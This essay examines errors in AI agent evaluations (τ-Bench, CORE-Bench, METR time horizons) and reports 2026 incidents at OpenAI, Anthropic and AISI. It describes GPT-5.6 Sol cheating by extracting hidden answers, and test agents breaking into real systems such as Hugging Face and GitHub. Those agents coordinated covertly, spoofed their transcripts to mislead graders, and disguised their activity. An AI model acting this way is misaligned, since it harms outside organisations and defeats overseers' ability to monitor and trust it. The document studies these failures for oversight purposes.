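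### From 20.8 to 40.0 percent

Kirgis and colleagues report results as pass^5, the probability that an agent succeeds at a task five times out of five. Suppose there are T tasks, and an agent attempts task i a total of nᵢ times and succeeds cᵢ times. The estimate is

pass^5 = (1/T) × Σ C(cᵢ, 5) / C(nᵢ, 5)

where C(n, 5) is the number of ways to choose five attempts from n. With nine successes in ten attempts, a task contributes 126/252, or 0.5. With only five attempts, it contributes 1 if all five succeed and 0 otherwise. The measure is much stricter than average accuracy, which would be 90 percent for the agent with nine successes.

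The 13 agents had an average pass^5 of 20.8 percent on all 50 tasks and 40.0 percent on the 25 tasks without faults. They must therefore have averaged 1.6 percent on the 25 faulty tasks (2 × 20.8 − 40.0).

The paper concludes that the original benchmark hid about half of the agents' capability. But low success was one of the signs that drew attention to suspect tasks, and the judges looked for faults only in failed runs. Dropping the lowest-scoring half of any test raises the average, even if every task is sound. If agents scored 40 percent on 25 moderately hard tasks and 1.6 percent on 25 very hard ones, dropping the very hard ones would produce the same rise, from 20.8 to 40 percent. Even if agents had failed every dropped task, the average would have risen only to 41.6 percent, so the reported gain is almost the maximum.

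The doubling is therefore weak evidence that the tasks were faulty. The tasks themselves show this more directly, and in cases such as the $150 certificate the evidence is hard to dispute. How the agents would have done with the faulty tasks repaired is less clear. Some of those tasks may also have been difficult, in which case 40 percent is too high an estimate for the full set after repairs.

Cuadron and colleagues repaired the tasks and ran three models on both the original and repaired versions. The table shows average accuracy over three runs, so its figures are not comparable with pass^5 scores.

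| Model | Original tasks | Repaired tasks | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 45.3% | 78.9% | 33.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 51.3% | 72.1% | 20.8 |
| Qwen3-Thinking | 49.3% | 58.5% | 9.2 |

The repaired version keeps the full set of tasks, so these gains cannot come from dropping hard ones. GPT-5 also moved from last place to first, so the faults had affected the ranking as well as the scores. Besides correcting the answer key, the Amazon team judged that 31 of the 50 instructions lacked detail and expanded the customers' instructions, which may have made some tasks easier than intended. The faults clearly lowered scores, but by amounts that varied widely between models.

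### How accurate the judges were

Precision is the share of flagged tasks that are faulty, and recall is the share of faulty tasks that a reviewer flags. Kirgis and colleagues calculated both by treating their own list of 25 as correct.

| Reviewer | Tasks flagged | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 35 | 0.66 | 0.92 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 33 | 0.73 | 0.96 |
| Amazon's team | 24 | 0.83 | 0.80 |

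The two models missed few faulty tasks but flagged too many sound ones. GPT-5 flagged 23 of the 25 faulty tasks, along with 12 sound ones. Dropping every task it flagged would have left only 15, two of them faulty. Docent had higher precision on HAL's logs, probably because it is easier to tell whether an agent ignored an instruction than whether the agent or the benchmark caused a failure.

The recall figures may be too high. The researchers checked the tasks after seeing the models' verdicts, so they were probably less likely to notice a fault that both models had missed. The 50 tasks also include the ones they used to refine the rubric, although they recommend testing a rubric on held-out transcripts.

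The comparison with Amazon's review is more informative because the two teams worked independently. They agreed on 41 of the 50 tasks, 20 as faulty and 21 as sound. If each team had flagged the same number of tasks at random, they would have agreed on about 25. Kirgis and colleagues flagged five tasks that Amazon's team did not, and Amazon's team flagged four others. One disagreement looks like an oversight, because Amazon's team flagged task 46 but not task 45, which has the same problem with a certificate according to Kirgis and colleagues.

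Other disagreements probably arise because reviewers tolerate different amounts of ambiguity. Scores on a "cleaned" benchmark are therefore comparable only if they cover the same tasks. HAL's page for its cleaned version, headed *Benchmark*, leaves out 24 tasks instead of 25. Amazon's team flagged 24, and the page cites their paper.

### Whether model judges only move the problem

Kirgis and colleagues discuss an objection to this kind of analysis. If language models are too unreliable for us to trust their scores without checking, the language models used to check those scores must be evaluated too. Using them as judges is also expensive, since a transcript can run to a million tokens. An evaluator with a fixed budget might do better to buy more runs or more tasks.

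They reply that looking for one specific behaviour in a finished transcript is much easier than acting coherently over thousands of steps, so a model that is a poor agent can still be a competent reader. Reading a transcript also costs less than running an agent, because a judge goes through the transcript only a few times, while an agent processes its growing context at every step. They claim only that the judges provide useful information at a reasonable cost, not that they solve the problem.

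The reply is convincing about extra runs, because repeating the certificate task a thousand times would only measure the wrong score more precisely. Transcripts also contain information that no number of passes and failures would reveal. In 13 of the sound tasks, the simulated customer presses the agent to break the policy. GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini 2.5 Flash had about the same pass^5, but GPT-4 Turbo was roughly four times as likely to give in.

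The judges saved less work on τ-Bench than the reply might suggest. Their precision was about 0.7, so a person would still have to check all 33 or 35 flagged tasks, out of only 50. They would save more work on a benchmark with thousands of tasks and few faults, although more of the flags might then be false. In practice, the regress ends when a person can check the judge's reasons. If a judge reports that the answer key calls for sending a certificate and quotes the rule against it, anybody can confirm this in a minute, even if the judge is generally unreliable.

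### A better scaffold for CORE-Bench

CORE-Bench tests whether an agent can reproduce the results of published scientific papers. In the hardest version, the agent has to install the software a paper's code needs, run the code and answer questions about the results. In late November 2025, HAL reported that Claude Opus 4.5 scored 42 percent with CORE-Agent, HAL's scaffold for the benchmark.

Nicholas Carlini, a researcher outside the HAL team, then told the team that the model did far better in a scaffold built on Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. He had also found answers that the grader wrongly rejected. The team spent three days checking his findings. On 3 December, Sayash Kapoor announced the corrected result in a post, *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)*.

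The leaderboard page, *CORE-Bench Hard*, gives only percentages, but its single-run scores are multiples of 2.22 points, or one task in 45, so readers can calculate how many tasks were correct in each run.

| Scaffold and grading | Tasks correct | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| CORE-Agent, automatic grading | 19 of 45 | 42.2% |
| Claude Code, automatic grading | 35 of 45 | 77.8% |
| Claude Code, corrected by hand | 42 of 44 | 95.5% |

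About two-thirds of the rise came from the scaffold and one-third from the grading. The split is approximate because the team corrected the scores for only one of the two scaffolds. The grader may also have rejected correct answers from CORE-Agent, the other scaffold. Re-scoring CORE-Agent's stored outputs under the corrected rules would show how many, and any increase in its score would reduce the scaffold's share of the rise.

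Switching from CORE-Agent to Claude Code raised Claude Sonnet 4 from 33 to 47 percent and Claude Sonnet 4.5 from 44 to 62, but Claude Opus 4.1 scored 51 percent with CORE-Agent and 42 with Claude Code. Each figure comes from a single run, and the difference for Opus 4.1 is only four tasks, so it could be due to chance. That is much less plausible for the 16-task difference with Opus 4.5. Kapoor was unsure of the cause and suggested that Anthropic might have tuned its newer models to work with Claude Code, or that CORE-Agent's detailed instructions helped weaker models but hindered a stronger one.

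### A tolerance of zero

To decide how close a numerical answer had to be, the benchmark's authors had run each paper's code three times and calculated a 95 percent prediction interval. This is a range that should contain the result of the next run 95 percent of the time. The standard formula for three runs is

mean ± 4.30 × s × √(1 + 1/3)

where s is the standard deviation of the three results. The interval extends about five standard deviations on either side. If the runs gave 0.80, 0.82 and 0.84, s would be 0.02, and the grader would accept anything from about 0.72 to 0.92.

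If the code gives exactly the same number every time, s is zero and the interval has no width. An agent that reported 0.8200001 instead of 0.82, because its computer rounded an intermediate step differently, would fail. Grading was therefore strictest for the papers with the most stable results. A small minimum tolerance would have prevented this.

Kirgis and colleagues attribute the whole 17-point shortfall to these intervals, but the post describes other causes too. Some tasks were vague enough to have more than one valid answer, and Opus 4.5 often used a correct method that the authors had not expected. One task had become impossible because the paper's code needed a dataset from a web address that no longer worked.

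### Nine faulty tasks and seven more passes

The post reports grading errors in nine tasks. The team marked Opus 4.5's answers to eight of them as correct and removed the impossible one. Adding eight passes to the original 35 would give 43 out of 44, but the published score corresponds to 42, which matches the post's statement that two tasks still failed.

The figures fit if one of the nine tasks had already counted as a pass. The grader may have accepted the answer to one of the eight despite the fault, or the agent may have passed the impossible task. A list of marks before and after the correction would show which happened. In either case, the net gain was seven, and the benchmark caused eight of the agent's ten original failures.

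The CORE-Bench team manually validated every paper's results before including it, so careless design does not explain the faulty tasks. When the team built the benchmark, the best agents solved about 20 percent of the tasks. An agent at that level fails 36 of 45, so the nine faulty tasks could account for at most a quarter of its failures. Kapoor concludes that automatic grading worked well up to about 80 percent accuracy and that the remaining tasks needed manual grading.

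Passing answers need manual review too. The post does not describe any check of them, although HAL's earlier logs included CORE-Bench agents that guessed results or typed invented values into a script instead of reproducing the paper. The leaderboard gives a hand-corrected score only for its top entry. Claude Sonnet 4.5 in Claude Code is still listed at 62 percent, and some of its 17 failures may come from the same grading errors. Until someone corrects its score too, the fair comparison is with Opus 4.5's uncorrected 78 percent.

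## METR's time horizons: errors in scoring and statistics

METR (Model Evaluation & Threat Research) is a nonprofit that tests how much AI agents can do without help. Its best-known result is a chart of "time horizons", which express a model's ability as a length of time. METR fits a curve to the scores rather than averaging them, and reads the result off the curve, so a statistical mistake can distort a result even if every transcript and score is correct. METR has corrected errors in its scoring, its tasks and its curve fitting.

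### From marks to hours

A model's 50 percent time horizon is the time a skilled person needs for tasks that the model completes in half of its attempts. The model usually works several times faster than the person.

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the time-horizon measure with 170 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest take a person about a second, such as picking the file most likely to contain a password, and the longest take 30 hours. Professionals with about five years' experience attempted most of the tasks, and the geometric mean of their times on successful attempts became the task's length. Each model tried each task about eight times, and a threshold for each task converted the result to a pass or a fail.

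The probability that a model passes a task of length t is modelled as a logistic curve:

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here h is the model's time horizon, because p is one half when t equals h. The slope β determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. METR chooses the h and β that make the observed passes and failures most likely. A task from a family of n similar tasks gets a weight of 1/√n, so that large families do not dominate.

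Suppose an agent passes 80 percent of its attempts at one-hour tasks and 20 percent at 16-hour tasks. Its odds of passing are 4 to 1 on the short tasks and 1 to 4 on the long ones. The formula gives these odds as (h/t)^β, so h^β = 4 and (h/16)^β = 1/4. Dividing the first equation by the second gives 16^β = 16, so β is 1 and h is 4 hours. The agent would pass 80 percent of the time on tasks of length h × (1/4)^(1/β), or one hour.

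### A scoring bug and seven faulty tasks

The first correction was to the scoring of finished runs, a late step in the evaluation. In autumn 2025, METR announced a horizon of 113 minutes for Claude Sonnet 4.5, but a scoring bug had made the figure too low. METR's January 2026 table lists 122 minutes for the same model on the original tasks, about 8 percent more. An evaluator needs only the stored submissions to fix a bug of this kind.

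The same table also lists GPT-5.1-Codex-Max at 173 minutes, up from 162 in METR's November 2025 report on that model. The two increases are similar in size and may have the same cause. METR's public change log has no entry for either, so readers can't learn from it which runs changed from fail to pass.

For the November report, METR also read many of the failed runs by an earlier version of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. Some had failed because the task was ambiguous or assumed a tool the agent didn't have. Leaving out seven such tasks raised the model's horizon by 28 percent, from 2 hours 42 minutes to 3 hours 28 minutes, and raised GPT-5's by about the same proportion. METR called the procedure highly biased because it had looked for faulty tasks only among failed runs. The reviews of τ-Bench Airline had the same weakness.

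Faulty tasks matter more for better agents, as they did on CORE-Bench. METR calculated the time horizon of a hypothetical agent that matches the best real agent's performance on each task. Removing the seven faulty tasks raised its horizon by more than 50 percent, from about 10 hours to 15 hours 35 minutes.

### The January 2026 revision

METR then revised the suite, removing 15 tasks, updating 53 and adding 73, which brought the total to 228. According to METR, the removed and updated tasks generally had confusing descriptions, errors in the scoring function, or loopholes that let an agent pass without doing the work. For 13 of the 53 updated tasks, METR changed only the estimate of how long a person needs, which requires a new curve fit but, unlike a change to the task itself, no new runs.

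METR re-estimated time horizons for only 14 of the 33 models it had measured before, partly because some of the others were no longer available. It had run two older models on the new tasks just before they were withdrawn. When it recalculated the long-term trend, it kept the old figures for GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5.

At the same time, METR replaced its own harness, Vivaria, with Inspect, an open-source harness from the UK's AI Security Institute. Because the tasks and the harness both changed, nobody could tell from a new score alone which change had affected it. METR therefore ran several models under both harnesses, including three that it ran with both sets of tasks under each harness. OpenAI's o3 had the following time horizons.

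| Harness | Old tasks | New tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Vivaria | 94 minutes | 116 minutes |
| Inspect | 78 minutes | 119 minutes |

o3 did significantly better under Vivaria on the old tasks, but the harness made almost no difference on the new ones, so the rise in o3's horizon came from the tasks. METR did not include GPT-5 in this comparison, although GPT-5's horizon rose the most of any model in its table, by 55 percent, from 138 to 214 minutes. METR attributes the changes in general mainly to the tasks and to random variation between runs, but readers cannot check how much each contributed for GPT-5.

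The horizons of older models fell, with one version of GPT-4 going from 8.5 minutes to 3.6, while those of recent models rose. This made progress since 2023 look faster, with horizons doubling every 131 days instead of every 165. METR thinks the new tasks differ slightly in difficulty from the old ones and acknowledges that this changed the quantity it was estimating, so the revision was only partly a correction. METR kept the old figures online beside the new ones, so readers can at least avoid comparing figures from different suites.

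### A penalty that flattened the curves

The third correction, on 3 March 2026, concerned regularisation. This is a penalty in a statistical fit that pulls the estimates towards a default value, usually to stop them from following random noise. METR's program chose the curve that maximised

C × (log-likelihood) − β²

with C set to 10. The log-likelihood measures how well the curve fits the marks. The second term penalised steep slopes and so made every curve a little too flat. METR now describes this as a mistake. It raised C to 100,000, which leaves the penalty with no practical effect, and recent models' horizons fell by up to 20 percent. Claude Opus 4.6, the leading model at the time, had a horizon of 11 hours 59 minutes after the fix. METR fits each model's curve separately from stored pass rates and task lengths, so the correction needed no new runs.

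The effect of a flatter curve depends on where most of the tasks lie. Suppose the curve has to match an agent's 80 percent pass rate on one-hour tasks, and the penalty lowers β from 1 to 0.9. The horizon rises from 4 hours to 4^(1/0.9), or 4.7 hours. If an agent passes 20 percent of one-hour tasks, the same change lowers its horizon from 15 minutes to 13. An agent that passes half of them keeps a horizon of one hour. In METR's real data, the penalty likewise tended to raise the horizons of strong models and lower those of weak ones, with less effect on those in between.

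For a strong model, there is also little data to fit the curve at long task lengths. The suite has no tasks longer than 30 hours and few that the best models reliably fail, so their horizons depend heavily on extrapolation from shorter tasks, which they nearly always pass. METR showed this by changing Opus 4.6's results so that it passed every task shorter than 15 minutes. The altered results were strictly better, but the estimated horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, because removing the occasional failures on easy tasks made the fitted curve steeper. A bug that wrongly fails a top model on easy tasks could therefore raise its horizon, and someone looking only for bugs that lower the horizon would not suspect it.

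Kwa and colleagues tested different strengths of regularisation in 2025 and concluded that the growth trend was not sensitive to them. This conclusion did not cover the horizons of individual models. The best model they tested had a horizon of under two hours, well inside the range of the tasks, where a slightly wrong slope has little effect on the estimate. The mistake mattered more as models improved, although the code stayed the same.

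The choice of curve remained open after METR removed the penalty. METR tested how well about ten alternatives predicted results on task families left out of the fit. The best was a logistic curve with one slope shared by all models. It would put Opus 4.6's horizon at a little over 8 hours, so a reasonable choice of curve changes the figure more than the mistake did.

A 20 percent correction matters even though METR (2026), in a note on the measure's limitations, puts the error bars at roughly a factor of two in each direction. Most of that uncertainty comes from which tasks are in the suite and tends to shift all models in the same direction, whereas the penalty pushed strong and weak models in opposite directions, which would make progress look faster than it was.

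### Three horizons for GPT-5.6 Sol

In June 2026, METR could not settle on a time horizon for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol because the model cheated so often. METR (2026) defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task forbids. On one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. On another, its intermediate submissions contained code that revealed information about the hidden tests. METR detected a higher rate of cheating in Sol than in any public model it had tested with the same type of scaffold.

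| Treatment of cheating attempts | Time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's standard rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | over 270 hours | not given |

Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* points out that 270 hours is nearly seven working weeks, while 11.3 hours would put Sol roughly level with Opus 4.6.

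None of the three treatments is a bug, but each has a drawback. Counting a cheating attempt as a failure is reasonable because the agent has not done the work, but it can understate the agent's ability, since the agent might have been able to do the task honestly. Counting the attempt as a success rewards the agent for finding a hole in the test. Leaving it out is not neutral if the agent cheats mostly on tasks it finds hard. For Sol, leaving out these attempts also left METR with no data on several of the long tasks that are most informative about a strong model.

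The invented agent with a four-hour horizon shows how the choice can have such a large effect. Suppose it made ten attempts at 16-hour tasks, with two honest passes, three honest failures and five cheating attempts. If the cheating attempts count as failures, its pass rate on these tasks is 20 percent and its horizon is 4 hours, as before. If they are excluded, its pass rate is 40 percent and its horizon is about 8.5 hours. If they count as successes, its pass rate is 70 percent, and the curve is so flat that it doesn't reach 50 percent until about 1,250 hours, although the agent never attempted a task longer than 16 hours.

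How cheating was scored had made much less difference seven months earlier. METR reported that counting cheating as success raised GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's horizon from 2 hours 42 minutes to 3 hours 50 minutes, an increase of about 40 percent. For Sol, the highest figure is about 24 times the lowest.

Even the lowest figure depends on finding the cheating, because any cheating METR misses still counts as a pass. METR searches the transcripts with language models and keywords, and also flags runs by hand. Several people then review the flagged runs and decide which to re-score. A reader with only the final marks could reproduce the 11.3-hour figure but not the other two, because cheating attempts would look the same as honest failures. To calculate all three, the reader needs the original mark and a label for each cheating attempt, as well as the transcripts to check whether the labels are right.

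METR did not consider any of the three numbers a robust measurement. It still judged, based on the long-term trend and other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared, that Sol was not significantly beyond the best existing models at software and research tasks. That conclusion is reasonable, but it is no longer based mainly on METR's own runs.

### What an outsider can check

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* is a public page with the current horizons, the results by task, a dated change log, and links to the raw data and analysis code. An outsider can use these to trace a horizon back through the curve to the model's success rate on each task and the task's estimated length. The regularisation mistake was in this part of the pipeline, so anyone with the code and data could have found it.

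As of early September 2026, METR's change log had an entry for nearly every batch of new models but for only one of the three corrections. In that entry, for 3 March, METR mentioned a regularisation mistake but didn't give the old and new values, which it explained elsewhere. The January revision was missing from the log, although METR described both versions of the suite on the page and linked to the announcement. Sol was also missing. METR's policy is to publish a horizon once the model is public and METR has an estimate it is confident in.

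Tracing a score back to what the agent did is much harder. METR keeps about 85 percent of the tasks private so that developers don't train models on them, and Kwa and colleagues link to full transcripts only for some of the public ones. Outsiders therefore have to trust METR that the private tasks are sound and correctly scored. The public tasks may not be representative. Without them, Opus 4.6's horizon falls from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes, mostly because of four research tasks on which it did far better than its predecessor. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the public tasks, and METR thinks the scores are legitimate.

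Outsiders have analysed METR's published data. *How to game the METR plot* counts only 14 tasks that take a person between one and four hours, the range in which the best models advanced during 2025. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) refitted the results of 26 models on 228 tasks without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time, and found that two-minute tasks were almost as hard for the models as 30-minute tasks. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

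Another reanalysis concerns the human times at the start of the pipeline. METR had measured times for only 5 of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or more, and estimated the rest. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a blog post of 29 November, carried the uncertainty in these times through to the results, using code written almost entirely by AI. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every variation. The horizons were less stable, and accounting for people's failed attempts raised them by 28 to 47 percent. If stronger professionals tended to attempt the harder tasks, those tasks would look shorter than they are, and the doubling time could be wrong. ErnestScribbler could not test for this bias with the public data and asked METR for the data needed.

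METR published new results on 20 November 2026. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) describes these capabilities as increasingly hard to measure. The update adds much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an article in MIT Technology Review. In one new task, models designed AI evaluations, and METR's researchers scored the designs and considered none of them useful. To check such a score, a reader would need the design and the researchers' reasons for rejecting it, because rerunning a grading program can't reproduce the researchers' judgement.

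## The 2026 test incidents: tracing outside harm to an evaluation run

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) each disclosed that agents under test had acted against real people or organisations on the internet. All three were testing hacking skills and had switched off some of the safeguards used in the public versions of the models. In the earlier cases, somebody doubted a reported result and traced it to its source, but here the harm happened outside the test and nobody could have found it by checking the scores.

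| | OpenAI | Anthropic | AISI |
|---|---|---|---|
| First outside action | 11 July | April | 25 July |
| Tester's first notice | 19 July | 23 July | 28 July |
| Link to an evaluation | 20 July | 24 July | 28 July |
| Public disclosure | 21 July | 30 July | 4 August |
| From action to link | 9 days | 85 to 114 days | 3 days |
| From link to disclosure | 1 day | 6 days | 7 days |

Anthropic gives only the month of its earliest incident, so its delay is a range. The date of AISI's disclosure comes from Stratfor's *AI Agents Demonstrate Unsanctioned Deceptive Activity* (2026). The OpenAI column starts when agents first obtained data from the internal systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Agents in unrelated OpenAI research had already written files to Hugging Face under other people's accounts on 26 May, but OpenAI doesn't say when it discovered this.

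### How OpenAI found the link to Hugging Face

Hugging Face announced on 16 July that somebody had broken into its systems. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer asking whether its own data was affected.

On 19 July, a monitoring tool flagged unusual account activity in Artifactory, a store of software packages that OpenAI ran for agents under test. In its technical report of 26 August, OpenAI says it traced the activity to ExploitGym, a benchmark of hacking tasks. Responders began stopping the runs about five and a half hours after the alert. They did not yet suspect a connection with Hugging Face, because the agents were now attacking OpenAI's own systems.

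The next day, responders searched files that agents had stored in an outside account. They found Hugging Face credentials and asked Hugging Face to cancel them. Hugging Face had already replaced two of them after the break-in. Its investigators had also found the same outside account and the network name of OpenAI's Artifactory server. The credentials, the account and the server name matched across the two companies' records, which is strong evidence because the companies had kept those records independently.

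The discovery also depended on luck. The alert on 19 July was about a different attack, and nothing in OpenAI's account suggests that its monitoring would otherwise have led it to Hugging Face. Hugging Face might have identified OpenAI from the server name, but OpenAI doesn't say when Hugging Face first noticed the name.

### Warnings that did not stop the tests

OpenAI had noticed parts of the problem much earlier. Its agents had been using Artifactory as a message board, leaving notes there for one another. In late May, an internal team saw an agent using the board and agents reaching the internet without permission.

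On 27 June, a security tool detected scanning inside the research network. Responders linked it to an ExploitGym run and saw that agents were using Artifactory to exchange messages and get through the network. The staff on call advised that the run didn't have to stop. They had traced the activity correctly two weeks before agents reached Hugging Face's internal systems. OpenAI doesn't explain why they let the run continue.

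The agents then overloaded Artifactory. On 5 July, responders found that agents had gained administrator control of it, so they took it offline and replaced it. Tests of hacking skills resumed on 7 July. According to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for security incidents still did not know about the message board or understand its significance, although responders had identified it eight days earlier. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes these as warning signs that the company missed and failed to act on. OpenAI concedes only that some early signals could have led to an earlier response.

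OpenAI also says that its current system for monitoring models' written reasoning would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. This is plausible, but OpenAI expanded the system after the incident, when it knew what to look for, and it gives no false-alarm rate. An earlier alert would have helped only if somebody had stopped the run. OpenAI now expects staff to pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that a severe alert is false.

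### What METR saw for itself

OpenAI invited METR to investigate the agents' behaviour. Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) covers 26 June to 13 July, a period OpenAI chose. The investigation did not cover OpenAI's response, so OpenAI is the only source for the ignored warnings and the match on 20 July.

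METR examined a copy of the main message board, with more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 1,300 transcripts that included the models' reasoning. OpenAI had extracted both sets of records. From these records, METR estimated that roughly 1,200 agents had used the board and 700 had joined the attack. About 95 percent of the agents involved ran on an internal research model and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol.

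OpenAI had first supplied about 285 transcripts, found by searching for signs of the intrusion. After METR pointed out gaps, OpenAI supplied a larger set, chosen by searching ExploitGym transcripts for the board's address. To check how complete this set was, METR drew 100 messages from the board at random and looked for the transcript in which an agent had written each one. If OpenAI had left out many transcripts, METR would have found messages that matched none in the set. METR concluded that the agents in its set had written well over 95 percent of the relevant messages.

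METR received only one transcript from before 6 July and none of the messages from the earlier board. OpenAI told METR that replacing Artifactory had erased those messages, but OpenAI's own report says that it preserved the old storage. Both statements could be true if the messages survive on the old disks, where someone could still examine them. METR also had no direct access to OpenAI's systems, and OpenAI had restricted access to the research model, so METR could not test whether the model would repeat its behavior.

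The transcripts had approximate start and end times but no times for individual actions, which OpenAI said it could not reconstruct in the time available. METR estimated those times and checked its method against exact times that OpenAI retrieved for 20 actions. OpenAI's own chronology gives events to the minute but does not name the log behind most entries. METR relied on accounts by OpenAI and Hugging Face for the technical details of what happened inside Hugging Face. Hugging Face had published a post-mortem in July, as Fortune (2026) reports. METR could confirm from the transcripts that the agents lost access on 13 July, the date Hugging Face gives.

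OpenAI could redact non-public information from METR's report. METR states that OpenAI removed nothing important to the report's conclusions, except where the report notes otherwise.

The transcripts were too long for three people to read, so METR had agents built on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack, do much of the analysis. METR found that Sol often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about, and in one case failed to make clear that an agent had behaved maliciously and deceptively. METR noticed no deliberate lies in the analysis but could not rule them out. Having a model from another developer analyze at least some of the transcripts would have been a useful check.

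### Transcripts that agents had altered

At least 96 of the transcripts METR examined, or about 7 percent, contain false records of the agents' actions. Some agents had found a way to make the transcript show one command while the computer ran another. In one transcript, a command that should have printed "REAL" is followed by the output "SPOOFTEST". The agents believed a grader would read their transcripts to check whether they had solved the tasks honestly, but OpenAI did not use such a grader.

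All the false entries METR found were small, obvious tests, but METR acknowledges that more careful ones would be harder to detect. OpenAI says none of the tampering it observed affected the logs its graders or monitors see. That is hard to reconcile with METR's finding unless those logs differ from the transcripts METR received, and OpenAI does not address this.

The copy of the message board may also be unreliable. OpenAI made it on 20 July, a day after agents had gained administrator rights over the computers that stored the board. METR found no successful deletions and thinks material changes are unlikely, but it had no transcripts from 19 July. OpenAI also reinstalled the software on compromised machines to remove the agents' access. It doesn't say whether it first copied the disks to preserve the evidence on them.

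### Anthropic's unread transcripts

OpenAI's disclosure on 21 July prompted Anthropic to search its own records. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the company began the search on 23 July and stopped all its tests of hacking skills that day. By the next day, it had found three incidents in which Claude models had gained access to the systems of real organisations. The incidents involved six of the 141,006 runs it reviewed.

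Evidence of the earliest incident had been in the transcripts since April, but Anthropic overlooked it for roughly three months. Once Anthropic looked, it found the evidence in about two days. Anthropic acknowledges that it and Irregular, the company that provided the test environment, could have reviewed the transcripts or network logs more thoroughly. Monitoring the logs during the runs could also have exposed the problem sooner.

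No outside party had complained about the incidents. The two organisations that Anthropic reached had not noticed the activity, and Anthropic was still trying to contact the third when it published its account. In one incident, a model published a harmful software package that ran on 15 real computers. The package registry's security system removed it after about an hour, but Anthropic learned of the incident only from its own review.

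Anthropic doesn't describe how it searched the transcripts. Reading them all in two days would have meant getting through 49 a minute, so software presumably did most of the sorting. Without an estimate of how many cases the search could have missed, the count of three cases is a minimum. Outsiders could not check the search at the time. Anthropic promised to publish one lightly redacted transcript and was discussing a review that would give METR access to all the transcripts.

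### AISI's 122 runs

AISI was comparing two simulated computer networks on which agents practise attacks. On the morning of 28 July, its security monitoring flagged data leaving through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), the evaluation team began reading the agent's activity within minutes. They found that it had submitted malicious code to a public project on GitHub, a site where programmers share software. A project maintainer had refused the code. The team stopped every run within an hour of the alert.

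The alert led AISI to one run. AISI then reviewed all 122 runs, using software to scan the transcripts and experts to analyse them, and found 19 unsanctioned actions in ten runs, dating back to 25 July. The transcripts were especially important because the agent had edited its earlier GitHub activity to look harmless after somebody there questioned its code. An investigator who had only the GitHub page could have been misled.

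Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions, in nine of its 43 runs (21 percent). GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs (3 percent), and the remaining five models took none. These runs were not independent, however. One agent left public messages offering to cooperate, along with instructions for using its accounts, and later agents found and used them. Most of the 19 actions belonged to a single line of activity by Mythos 5. An investigator may therefore also need the transcript of an earlier run to find out why a later agent acted as it did.

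### Where the causes lay

A network setting partly caused Anthropic's incidents. The prompt told the models that they had no internet access, but they did have it because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular. One fictional target also had the same name as a real company's web domain. Anthropic considers the incidents closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models' training.

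Its transcripts only partly support this. In all four runs of one incident, Claude Opus 4.7 eventually recognised that it was attacking a real system and continued. In another incident, an internal test model stopped when it realised this. The tasks differed, so this is not a controlled comparison of the models, but the network setting cannot explain why Opus 4.7 continued.

AISI had given its agents internet access so they could download tools. According to Out-Law, AISI's technical report lists five possible contributing factors, one of which is that nobody had told the agents what they must not do online. In some runs, a faulty prompt also led the agent to believe that it could not solve the task without exceeding its limits. AISI checked this explanation against its records and found that agents had also misbehaved in runs where they had the instructions they needed. The faulty prompt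 may have made the misbehaviour more likely, but agents also misbehaved without it.

At OpenAI, the tasks were a large part of the problem. ExploitGym had 898 tasks, including 198 that no model had solved, and some of those were probably impossible. The unsolved tasks made up 22 percent of the benchmark but 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to come up there as a solved one (0.93/198 divided by 0.07/700).

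OpenAI also traced the behaviour to training, where some agents had earned rewards by getting around the limits of their environment. During one of the training runs behind the research model, agents increasingly tried to probe the environment. METR did not examine the training, so this part of the explanation rests only on OpenAI's account. The Decoder reports that METR wants independent investigators to trace such behaviour to particular training runs, which could take weeks or months.

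OpenAI and METR also disagree about what the agents were looking for at Hugging Face. OpenAI says they were looking for solutions to their tasks, while METR concludes that they were mainly trying to find out how the grader worked. METR's explanation fits the order of events better, because the agents had worked out how to produce the answers by 9 July, two days before the break-in. The difference affects the remedy, because keeping solutions off the internet might deter an agent that is looking for answers, but not one that already has them and is trying to get them past the grader.

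## What an evaluation record should contain

METR had to estimate when OpenAI's agents took each action, and Baggerly and Coombes had to work out which cell lines Duke's unnamed columns described. Each had plenty of data but lacked a detail that would have taken almost no effort to save at the time. Evaluators should therefore decide what to record before the first run. Verma recommends creating the record before the model starts, because anyone reconstructing it later may miss the setting that changed the score.

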